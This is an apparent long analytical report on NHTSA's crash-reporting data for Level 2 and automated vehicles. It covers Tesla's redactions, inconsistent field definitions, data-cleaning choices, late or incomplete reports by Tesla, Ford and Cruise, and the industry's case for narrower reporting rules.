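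Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes in total. Even if every other carmaker published every narrative, about 85% of the reports would still lack a public one. A raw count like this does not show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous, and Lambert believes they drive more miles with driver assistance than any other make.

Tesla started offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 and at first redacted those crash narratives too, beginning with the three crashes covered in Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*. In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of all 17 robotaxi reports without the CBI claim, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Electrek gives no reason for the change. The Post's lawsuit did not force it, since the judge had ruled seven weeks earlier that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives.

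The 17 narratives, which cover July 2025 to March 2026, show how much the bare count had hidden:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six cases | 8 |
| The Tesla touched something stationary while the system was driving | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an obstacle | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |

The stationary objects included a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a parked tow truck. In one of the six crashes, the vehicle hit a curb after a tire burst on uneven pavement. These are Tesla's own accounts, so they may be more favorable to Tesla than a witness's would be. They helped the company because they showed that other people had caused many of the crashes.

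They also showed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes, which nobody could have learned from the count. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move, and the employee monitoring it from inside asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, after another request for help, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. All 17 reports list the ADS as engaged, so anyone simply counting ADS crashes would have attributed both to the software.

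Later robotaxi reports have stayed readable. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more reports in July, including one of another collision under a remote operator. The Dallas pothole report followed in the fall.

Tesla's driver-assistance reports remained redacted after the robotaxi narratives appeared. The 99.9% figure dates from September 2026, more than three months later. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's filing on a fatal crash confirmed driver assistance was engaged but contained redactions. On November 18, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still described the federal records as redacted.

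### Would disclosure help Tesla's competitors?

Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Tesla also wanted to keep details about driver behavior and road conditions private, according to Engadget.

A competitor would learn very little from a single crash report, so the argument for withholding the reports depends on volume. Nearly 4,000 narratives with version numbers would amount to a history of Tesla's development. A competitor could see which situations caused trouble, which release seemed to fix them, and whether new hardware made a difference, all without paying for the testing. A carmaker with 20 reports would reveal almost nothing in return. In Greenspan's case, the judge accepted that a competitor may be able to combine the withheld data with data that are already public and learn more than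 from either alone.

Disclosure might also make the reports less useful to NHTSA. The Order requires a narrative, but companies have some freedom in how much they write. If their lawyers expect every sentence to appear in the press, they may cut the narrative to the minimum.

The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for some details than for others. An explanation of why the software misclassified an object could help a rival engineer much more than a statement that the car hit a fence at 8 mph. The Order lets companies bracket only the confidential details, yet Tesla redacts virtually all its driver-assistance narratives. The judge in the Post's case accepted that NHTSA had met its duty to release whatever it could reasonably separate from the confidential parts, so this objection is to the policy more than to its legality.

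Competitors' behavior also weakens Tesla's argument. Electrek points out that Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all published detailed narratives while Tesla was redacting its robotaxi reports. These companies compete with Tesla for passengers and face the same risk of copying. The insurance-pricing study described earlier even sorted Waymo's crashes by software version, which is some of the analysis Tesla wants to prevent.

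Disclosure could still hurt Tesla, because a company with a good safety record benefits from publishing it and one with a worse record may not. Waymo's disclosures also concern a different kind of product from a driver-assistance system that customers use in their own cars. But if the expected harm comes from customers learning how often and why the cars crash, it is a weak reason for secrecy in a safety program, even where the law allows it.

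The best evidence against the argument is that Tesla has started publishing the narratives for its robotaxis, whose software is at least as commercially sensitive as its driver assistance. Tesla could reply that a few dozen robotaxi reports reveal far less than thousands of driver-assistance reports. That is a fair point about version numbers and long-term trends, but it does not explain why the public cannot read a basic account of a fatal crash.

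### Consumer Reports' objection and NHTSA's reply

In its comments on renewing the Order, Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, accepted that some technical details deserve protection as trade secrets but objected to treating the crash itself as a trade secret. For public-road crashes, it wanted "a heavy presumption of transparency", with secrecy as a rare exception at most. It was especially concerned about narratives, because they help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened.

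NHTSA replied in May 2026 that it must follow federal law and its own regulations, and that it had already limited claims of confidential business information (CBI) to a few fields. It said it cannot give the withheld information to third parties, including state governments. A state that allows robotaxis on its roads therefore gets the same redacted file from NHTSA as everyone else. The agency promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more.

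NHTSA has more freedom to disclose than its reply suggests. The reply is correct that NHTSA cannot publish whatever it likes, and the March ruling supports that position on Tesla's versions and narratives. But the Chief Counsel can reject a confidentiality claim or require a company to bracket a few words instead of a whole narrative. The Safety Act also allows some disclosures for safety reasons, an exception that NHTSA did not mention. Two months before the reply, a judge found that NHTSA had not justified its redactions of ODD answers and other manufacturers' information.

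Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the same point in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June. They wrote that NHTSA appears to have the authority to reject claims of confidential business information but does not use it against Tesla. They asked the agency to explain by July 6 why it lets the company redact its crash details.

NHTSA's power to ask a company for more details later helps outsiders only if those details become public. In December 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold material it had marked as confidential in its answers about 22 crashes reported under the Order (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). It made the same request in March 2026 for its answers about eight crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). NHTSA's investigators may therefore learn what happened in a crash while the public record stays as incomplete as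 it was after the first report.

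## Why do the same fields mean different things in different companies' reports?

Companies interpret the same form differently and run their fleets differently, so even in an unredacted field, the same answer can mean different things in Waymo's and Cruise's reports. Jang had to address these problems before comparing the crash types of ADS vehicles with those of human drivers, and measured how much difference each one made.

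Jang's ADS data combine the old and new versions of the Order's ADS file and cover crashes up to August 2026. The data on human-driven crashes come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS).

### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

| Step | Remaining | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| All ADS filings | 3,773 | |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 | 437 |
| Keep reports that confirm the ADS was engaged | 3,253 | 83 |
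| Remove parking lots | 3,031 | 222 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 | 363 |
| Remove cases that the narrative rules out | 2,450 | 218 |

Jang merged reports using NHTSA's Same Incident ID. The ID linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and its contractor Transdev, although Jang says people often describe it as linking only reports from the same company. Jang found only five pairs that the ID had missed, and confirmed them from narratives that cited each other's report numbers. The ID therefore seems to work well for ADS crashes, despite NHTSA's warning about faulty links. NHTSA encourages companies to cite the other report in the narrative, but Tesla nearly always redacts its narratives, so the ID is harder to check for Level 2 crashes.

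NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the data dictionary for the files up to June 2025, includes on-street parking in the category "Parking Lot". Removing that category can therefore remove a crash with a car parked at the curb of an ordinary street.

For the last step, Jang had a language model read the narratives and apply exclusions that IIHS had used in its own study. The model found 38 cases that were not crashes (such as a suspected collision that turned out to be a pothole), 11 on private property, and 174 in which the ADS was not engaged at impact. Five cases met two of these criteria, so Jang removed 218 in total. When it was unclear from the narrative whether an exclusion applied, Jang kept the case.

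In the 174 cases, the companies entered the ADS as engaged and Jang did not, but these aren't necessarily reporting errors, because the two used different definitions. The Order's field also covers the 30 seconds before the crash, while Jang asked only about the moment of impact. If a test driver takes the wheel two seconds before hitting another car, the ADS was engaged under the Order's definition but not under Jang's. Anyone who counts ADS crashes from the field alone will include crashes in which a human was driving at impact.

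Only 828 of the 2,450 crashes happened between 2021 and 2024, the years for which CRSS data exist. All of Jang's comparisons with human drivers use those 828 or a subset of them.

### Which cars were driverless?

Companies state on the form who was responsible for driving. NHTSA defines "None" as nobody being responsible for any part of the driving at the time, and "Remote" as a person outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". A robotaxi with nobody inside and a helper on call in an office arguably fits both definitions. Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars, while Cruise always entered "Remote".

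As a result, in the 2021–2024 data, 455 of the 456 crashes with "None" in this field are Waymo's. Anyone who filtered on "None" would conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes, and any average for "driverless cars" would effectively be Waymo's average.

Including "Remote" raises the total to 576 crashes, 121 of them from companies other than Waymo. But the field does not distinguish a remote operator on standby from one who is driving, so this wider group may include crashes in which a remote operator was driving, as in two of the Tesla robotaxi crashes described earlier. Jang therefore ran the main comparisons with and without the "Remote" crashes.

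### Does a tow mean a serious crash?

One of Jang's definitions of a police-reportable crash is a severity threshold. Its broadest version counts any crash that caused an injury of grade B or worse on the police's KABCO scale, set off an air bag, or led to a tow.

The tow criterion does not reliably indicate damage in robotaxi crashes. In the full set of 2,450 crashes, tow trucks removed only the ADS vehicle in 791 cases and the other vehicle in 159. Jang argues that if damage explained the tows, ADS vehicles would be towed less often, because they are usually the stationary vehicle that someone else hits. In a separate study, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the ADS vehicle was stopped or parked in 54% of 1,477 crashes.

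Jang infers that fleets tow any car that cannot resume automated driving, even if a light knock has only put a sensor out of calibration. A private owner whose car had the same damage would drive it home. This explanation fits the imbalance well, but Jang has no towing records from the fleets to confirm it, and the form records only whether the vehicle was towed from the scene, not why.

1,052 crashes meet the severity threshold if any tow counts, but only 384 do if the tow must be of the other vehicle. The remaining 668, nearly two-thirds of the total, qualified only because the ADS vehicle was towed.

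This can make the data suggest a safety problem that does not exist. If any tow counts, backing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human ones, and same-direction sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share. A journalist could reasonably report that robotaxis are bad at reversing. If only the other vehicle's tow counts, no backing crashes remain and the sideswipe ratio falls to 0.34.

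A tow-away is also one of the triggers for a five-day ADS report. A company that sends a technician to recalibrate the car at the roadside may therefore file fewer five-day reports than one that sends a tow truck, even if their crashes are identical.

### Empty cars

In Jang's comparison, 28.1% of driverless crashes involved an injury, against 65.6% of crashes in human-driven cars. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that driverless crashes are less severe, because a driverless car can crash with nobody in it, which is rare for a human-driven car.

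But 87 of the 167 driverless cars in this comparison were empty:

| | Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 87 | 13.8% |
| Driverless, occupied | 80 | 43.8% |
| Driverless, all | 167 | 28.1% |
| Human-driven | 103,096 | 65.6% |

The gap between driverless and human crashes is 37.5 percentage points overall, but 21.8 points when the driverless car had someone inside. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference ((37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5). Fewer injuries are still a real benefit, but this share of the reduction comes from empty seats rather than better driving.

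The form has no field for the number of people in the car. Jang used the seat belt question instead, because one of its answers is that the vehicle had no passengers. This gave a usable answer for 99.8% of crashes and addressed a problem that IIHS had considered impossible to adjust for.

The 42% figure is rough. Cars with passengers may differ from empty ones in where, when and how fast they drive. The sample is also small, with 80 occupied cars, so a simple 95% interval for their injury share runs from about 33% to 55%.

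### What companies leave out of the narrative

The Order's coded fields do not follow the crash types in CRSS, so Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign CRSS crash types from the narratives. Jang gave the model each report's narrative, company name and report number, but not the coded fields, and then checked the model's answers against those fields. The answers matched the fields 99.6% of the time on whether the crash was on a public road, but only 74.4% on crash type.

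The model also judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Its instructions listed facts that required a "yes", including an injury, an air bag deployment or police attendance. Sometimes the model answered "no" although the company had entered one of these facts elsewhere on the form. Jang checked whether the model had overlooked the fact or the company had left it out of the narrative:

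| Fact in the coded fields | Crashes | Model answered "no" | Fact was in the narrative | Fact was missing from the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury or worse | 241 | 20 | 2 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Air bag deployment | 112 | 20 | 0 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Named police agency | 512 | 240 | 3 | 237 (46.3%) |

Company omissions caused almost all the conflicts. The true omission rates may be higher, because the model could still return "yes" on other grounds when the text didn't mention an air bag. Anyone who judges severity from narratives alone will therefore underestimate it.

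The model made mistakes too. Jang edited 50 narratives to see whether its answers changed. Adding a fact that should count, such as an injury, raised the answer in 94% to 100% of cases. But edits that should have made no difference changed it about 18% of the time, and renaming the company changed it 14% of the time.

A more worrying error concerned which vehicle struck the other. The form records which parts of each vehicle made contact or were damaged. Those fields indicated that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. Overall, the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 10.7% of crashes according to the contact fields and 4.1% according to the model.

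Jang had told the model to use only the geometry of the contact and to ignore fault. Jang thinks the model probably picked up the framing of the companies, which write the narratives. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined "struck" partly as being hit while "lawfully-proceeding", which invites a judgment about right of way. The error made the companies look better, and researchers who use a language model to code thousands of narratives could easily repeat it without noticing.

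Jang therefore used the contact fields to study rear-end crashes. Among those above the severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. The model's labels would have made the ratio lower.

Jang compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes, counting both "None" and "Remote" as driverless. Turns across another vehicle's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Both differences held under every definition Jang tried, but they don't measure crashes per mile, and the coded fields aren't enough to confirm which crashes involved a turn across another vehicle's path.

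### Injury grades and unclear answers

The Order's injury scale looks like KABCO, the police scale that grades the injury itself, but it is based on medical treatment. Under NHTSA's definitions for the files up to June 2025, an injury was "Serious" if it required hospitalization or emergency treatment, "Moderate" if the person sought other medical treatment, and "Minor" if no treatment was needed.

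The two scales can rank the same people in opposite order. Someone with a sore neck who gets emergency treatment as a precaution could be "Serious" in the Order's data but only C, a possible injury, on the police scale. Someone with a bleeding cut who needs no treatment could be "Minor" in the Order's data but B on the police scale. No conversion table can fix this, because you can't tell how bad an injury was from the treatment.

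Many fields also allow "Unknown" or "Other, see Narrative", and the second answer is useless if the company has redacted the narrative. A blank box for rain shows only that the company did not report rain, so the road may still have been wet. Similarly, "No Injuries Reported" does not establish that nobody was hurt.

One of Jang's checks shows how much these answers matter. To test the finding on turns without relying on the language model, Jang counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was making a left turn or U-turn, which deliberately overcounts turns across another vehicle's path. Even so, the share of these crashes among driverless crashes was only 0.57 to 0.82 times the human share. (Reweighting the human sample to match the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive later pushed this ratio above 1.) When Jang also counted crashes with "Other, see Narrative"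 or unknown movements, the ratio rose above 1 in nine of ten comparisons, so there were too many unclear entries for the check to rule out the opposite result.

NHTSA is trying to correct reports that confuse Level 2 systems with ADS. These errors also distort how severe the crashes in each category appear. Level 2 crashes must be reported only if they are serious, so filing one as an ADS crash makes the ADS data look more severe. If a company does not know which system was engaged, NHTSA leaves the report out of its charts.

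### Changes between versions of the files

Some fields have changed meaning or format over time. The changes to the system version field are the most awkward for anyone looking for a faulty software update. It was a single field until May 2023, when NHTSA split it into system, hardware and software versions. The form in use since June 2025 has a single field again, for the "automation feature version". Even with no redactions, a researcher would have to reconcile three formats to follow one company's software from 2021 to 2026.

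The injury field changed too. The Dallas pothole report from September 2026 lists a minor injury with hospitalization. Under the older definitions, an injury that required hospitalization counted as serious. A chart of serious injuries that spans June 2025 may therefore show a drop caused only by the new categories.

NHTSA has also corrected files after publishing them, so a researcher trying to reproduce an older study needs the same download as well as the same method. In the first release, in June 2022, faulty characters in the text cut some narratives short. In March 2023, NHTSA merged different spellings of company names, including Kia's and Lucid's. In November 2023, it fixed a problem that had scattered versions of the same report across the ADS, Level 2 and "Other" files. Before that fix, anyone who removed duplicates from each file separately could have counted one report two or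 three times.

### Three ways to clean the data

To predict how severe a crash's injuries would be, Li and colleagues used only the archived ADS file, which runs to June 2025. They merged reports much as Jang did, but also compared possible duplicates on details such as timing and the vehicles' movements. This reduced 2,295 rows to 1,520 incidents. They then removed 43 of these because the injury grade was invalid or another necessary field was missing.

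In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) looked for groups of similar crashes in the combined ADS and Level 2 data. They removed duplicate Report IDs but did not describe merging reports from different companies. Without such merging, a crash that both Cruise and General Motors reported would count twice.

| | Jang | Li and colleagues | Palit and colleagues |
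|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ADS, to August 2026 | ADS, to June 2025 | ADS and Level 2, to July 2024 |
| Rows at the start | 3,773 | 2,295 | 2,703 |
| Records at the end | 2,450 | 1,477 | 2,380 |
| Duplicates removed | Older versions and other companies' reports | Older versions and other companies' reports | Repeated Report IDs |
| Missing answers | Kept if the crash might qualify | Crash removed if a necessary field was missing | Filled with "Unknown" or the most common value |

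The periods and systems differ, so the final counts are not directly comparable, but several of the choices could change a result. Li and colleagues kept 98 parking-lot crashes, about 7% of their data, that Jang would have removed. They also removed 43 incidents for missing or invalid entries, which is more than the 32 crashes with a moderate or worse injury that remained. If even a few of the 43 involved such an injury, the study lost a noticeable part of the group that is hardest to predict.

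Filling gaps creates a different problem by adding invented values to the data. Palit and colleagues replaced missing numbers with the field's most common value, so a crash with no recorded speed would get the most common speed in the data. They dropped any field that was more than half empty, but in a field that was 40% empty, 40% of the values could still be invented.

Combining the two systems also affected a finding by Palit and colleagues, who reported that air bags deployed in most of the crashes. An air bag deployment is one of the few things that makes a Level 2 crash reportable, so this result is unsurprising in data that include Level 2 crashes. It is weak evidence of how often air bags deploy when these cars crash.

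The studies even differ on which month has the most crashes. Palit and colleagues found the most in August and linked this to the start of the school year. Li and colleagues' data peak in May, with 183 crashes, while August has 127, close to the monthly average of 123.

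## Which crashes are reported late, wrongly or never?

Under the Order, a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. A Level 2 crash therefore gets reported only if the company learns that it happened, that it was serious enough to report, and that driver assistance was engaged at the time or shortly before. Detailed telematics (data sent wirelessly from the vehicle to its maker) can supply all three facts. A maker without such data may have to wait for a customer, a lawyer or a journalist to get in touch.

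### Why Tesla files most of the reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, compared the companies' Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers reported 99 and 60, eight reported between 10 and 31, and nine reported fewer than 10.

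Telematics were the source for 83% of Tesla's reports and about 74% of all reports. From these percentages, one can work out roughly where everyone's reports came from:

| Source | Tesla | Other carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics | 2,020 | 100 |
| Anything else | 415 | 330 |

Without the telematics reports, Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 56%. Removing them all overcorrects, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes anyway, through a complaint or a lawsuit. The drop still suggests that detection explains much of Tesla's lead, but probably not all of it. Tesla's customers may also use driver assistance for more miles, or crash more often per mile while using it. Without mileage data, nobody can separate these explanations.

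Other carmakers have many cars that could generate reports. NTSB cites a PARTS study of carmakers, not including Tesla, that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet. Of their 2023 models, 54% had lane centering and adaptive cruise control, which together make up a Level 2 system. Drivers may not use these systems, but NTSB considered the gap in reports too large for differences between the systems to explain.

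### Two fatal crashes that Ford learned of late

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone, and two people died. Both Ford drivers were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company for details.

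Both cars could transmit data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its telematics programs to find crashes that fall under the Order, and the programs did not transmit whether an air bag had deployed. The program that collected continuous BlueCruise data captured none of the Philadelphia trip and only part of the San Antonio trip, with the data ending five and a half minutes before the crash. Ford's 911 Assist feature, which calls emergency services through the driver's phone, worked in Philadelphia, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was active. In San Antonio the feature made no call, probably because nobody had enabled it.

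These two cases were not unusual for Ford. NTSB listed the sources of all 35 Level 2 reports that Ford filed up to December 2025:

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 16 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 1 |
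| Unknown | 11 |

Even the two telematics entries are doubtful examples of a customer's car alerting Ford. One came from a test of a system still in development, and in the other, the driver reported the crash, according to the description.

The police can't easily fill this gap. Federal rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was active in these crashes. A fatal crash could therefore produce a police report, an insurance claim and a news story without anyone realizing that it belonged in the data collected under the Order.

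NTSB concluded that the Level 2 data probably do not include all of these crashes. Two late discoveries and very uneven counts make that a reasonable inference, but NTSB did not estimate how many crashes are missing. According to ArcaMax, Ford told reporters that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations.

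### Should companies have to look for crashes?

Consumer Reports cited the Ford case in its 2026 comments to NHTSA. It argued that a manufacturer can avoid reporting by saying it does not collect crash data from its cars, even while it uses other data from the same cars to develop its products. It proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should be required to identify and report incidents.

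NHTSA replied to comments on this definition by pointing out that notice is not limited to telematics. The Ford case partly supports this, since a forum post was enough to oblige Ford to report. But the reply doesn't address what Consumer Reports asked for, because the definition only determines what a company must do with information it has received and doesn't require the company to seek it out.

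The Consumer Reports proposal ties a company's duty to what its technology can do, so a company could reduce its duty by building cars that transmit less. NTSB avoids this problem by recommending that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to have telematics that notify the manufacturer of any crash the Order covers. Much of the technology already exists. NTSB notes that 16 carmakers offered automatic crash notification on at least some 2024 models, and that the European Union has required it since 2018. A US requirement would still leave out the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road.

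### Tesla's late reports

A company with good telematics can still report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into whether Tesla was meeting its reporting duties. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and blamed the delay on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

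In September 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 reports that it suspected were late. In the letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The deadline runs from notice, so a report filed seven months after a crash is on time if the company learned of the crash four days before filing it.

The letter also mentions possible technical causes, including communication faults in the cars and outages in the systems that search Tesla's data. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA added that some of Tesla's data sources had not been "identifying incidents as intended".

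Some crashes may be missing from the data. NHTSA had received allegations that customers told Tesla about crashes with driver assistance engaged and that Tesla did not report them. In its September letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every such crash. In its October letter, it replaced that request with a question about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telematics do not corroborate. It also asked in October why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been in the news. Because notice includes unverified allegations, a company that waited for its own data to confirm a complaint would leave out crashes it has to report.

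Late crash reports can delay the search for defects. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an investigation into how Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, performs in glare and other poor visibility. One of the crashes in that investigation, a fatal one, happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the system that detects poor camera visibility. Reports under the Order prompted NHTSA to open the investigation that October, and it might have done so sooner if Tesla had reported the fatal crash sooner. NHTSA also wrote that limits in how Tesla stored and labeled its data could have led to under-reporting of similar crashes.

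Tesla originally had until November 6, 2025 to answer the audit questions. By January 2026, the deadline had moved to January 16, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). When Tesla requested more time on that separate investigation, it complained that answering three large sets of questions at once was "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its answers. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty, or closed the audit.

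### What Cruise left out

A report can also be on time but seriously incomplete. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its one-day report on October 3. NHTSA found in a later consent order, a settlement with Cruise, that the report's narrative left out what the car did after it first stopped, including the dragging. The ten-day report also left this out, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and Cruise disclosed it in an update the following month.

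Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the aftermath of the crash before it filed the first report. SFist (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying that it discovered the omission by viewing that video. An outsider without access to the video would have seen only a public report of a pedestrian crash, filed on schedule, with no indication that the most disturbing part was missing.

Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the incident reasonably and in good faith. In September 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for complying with the Order. It also had to meet NHTSA every quarter (Insurance Journal, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*, 2024). The settlement covered several incomplete reports, two of them about the dragging.

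The crash had much larger consequences for Cruise than the reporting penalty. Fortune (2024) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's license to carry passengers without a human driver. Cruise also suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

### What the 2025 triggers removed

Since the June 2025 cuts, companies no longer report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because of a tow, or minor ADS crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle and the expected damage was no more than $1,000. Of the cuts, these two matter most for anyone studying trends.

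Suppose drivers using Level 2 systems had 200 reportable crashes a year under the old rules, and 60 of them qualified only because a vehicle was towed. The new rules would cut the count by 30% even if the roads were just as dangerous as before. The drop would also vary by company. A maker that learns of most crashes from air bag signals would lose few reports, while one that learns of them from customers might lose many.

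An analyst can partly correct the Level 2 trend by removing older reports that would not qualify today. The archived reports record injuries, air bag deployments and tows, although the injury categories have changed. The $1,000 rule is harder to apply to old ADS reports because it depends on what the company expected the damage to cost.

The change is also easy to miss. NTSB's report, published nine months after the change took effect, still lists a tow as a current Level 2 trigger. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized the new version for cutting the tow reports without addressing companies that underreport.

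Tesla's counts have risen despite the narrower rules. In September 2026, Lambert described the monthly totals as reaching new records. People may be driving more with the system on, crashes per mile may have increased, or Tesla's repaired data collection may be finding crashes that it used to miss. A rise or fall in the count is therefore a poor guide to safety.

### Events the Order never covered

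The Order covers only crashes, so it leaves out dangerous driving that ends without one. Sriram (2026) reported that in January 2026, NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations under FSD was based on 62 complaints and some media and crash reports. Tesla had no simple way to find the violations in its own records, so it searched by keyword and reviewed the results by hand. It had 8,313 records left to review and was getting through about 300 a day.

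NHTSA has received similar allegations about robotaxis from the public. In October 2026, it began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence consisted of three links to video footage, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Driverless cars have also obstructed police, fire trucks and ambulances. The Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix this problem, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Companies do not have to report such incidents under the Order unless they end in a crash.

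Minor Level 2 crashes are missing too. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" feature lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes an investigation into about 100 reported crashes, mostly into obstacles such as parked cars, garage doors and gates. None caused an injury, deployed an air bag or required a tow, so they fell below the Level 2 thresholds, and many probably happened on private property anyway. Yet the crashes showed a clear pattern. Many occurred early in a session, when the user or the car had a limited view.

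NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses. These reports could help analysts find a fault before it causes harm, and there would be more of them than crash reports. But near misses are harder to detect than crashes because they leave no damage and lead to no claim. Each company would have to define a near miss and then find them in its own data, so the company with the best sensors would probably report the most.

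NHTSA can require more reporting when it has a reason to. Under the 2024 settlement, Cruise had to report documented traffic violations and all software updates for two years.

### The industry's case for a narrower Order

Carmakers object that the Order already covers too much. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told NHTSA that companies do more work than the number of reports suggests, because they must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of injury, death and property damage a year under the older early warning rules. Many first accounts are ambiguous, so a company may have to keep following a case that it never reports.

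Ford's records support this argument. Ford told NTSB that only about 8% to 14% of the incidents it initially receives are potentially relevant to the Order. But the cost still looks modest. Even if each of the 18,000 claims took two hours to check, the time NHTSA allows for a full report, the total would be 36,000 hours, or about $4.5 million a year across the industry at NHTSA's labor rates. This estimate leaves out the cost of monitoring telematics and social media, but the 18,000 claims include many for cars without Level 2 systems.

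The Alliance asked for several changes:

- no reports for Level 2 systems
- no reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage
- a window of 5 seconds before the crash instead of 30
- a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days

It argued that Level 2 reports are unnecessary because NHTSA would still receive early warning reports and complaints from owners. Only 2 of Ford's 35 reports began with an owner's complaint to NHTSA, which suggests that Level 2 reports are still needed. NHTSA refused to drop them and said they had informed numerous investigations.

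The Alliance makes a better point about minor damage. A small bump that damages a sensor can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair, so a crash may meet the threshold with an expensive ADS vehicle but not with a cheaper car. But removing all crashes below $1,000 would not solve this, and it would remove minor crashes in which an ADS vehicle drove into something by itself.

The 5-second window comes from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance that the Alliance wants the US to match. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to cover the handoff between system and driver and to keep trends easier to compare, but it invited more data. The UN rule has the same weakness as the Order, since it covers only events that "the manufacturer becomes aware of".

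The Alliance also argued that a reporting system that may soon cover most new cars should go through a full rulemaking, with public notice and comment, instead of an order. NHTSA already plans such a rulemaking. The Alliance said it would support a national database to help develop federal rules for ADS vehicles if states and cities could not impose their own reporting requirements. Its complaint that the data lack mileage is fair, but that is at least as good a reason to collect mileage as to collect fewer crash reports.

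## Has anyone found a systematic failure with these data?

NHTSA has found at least one suspected failure with these data. Its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, mentioned earlier, began in October 2024 with four reports under the Order of a car crashing in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Outsiders have found it much harder. The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Electrek have worked with the public files. The Journal identified recurring types of crash, but it needed police records and video to do so.

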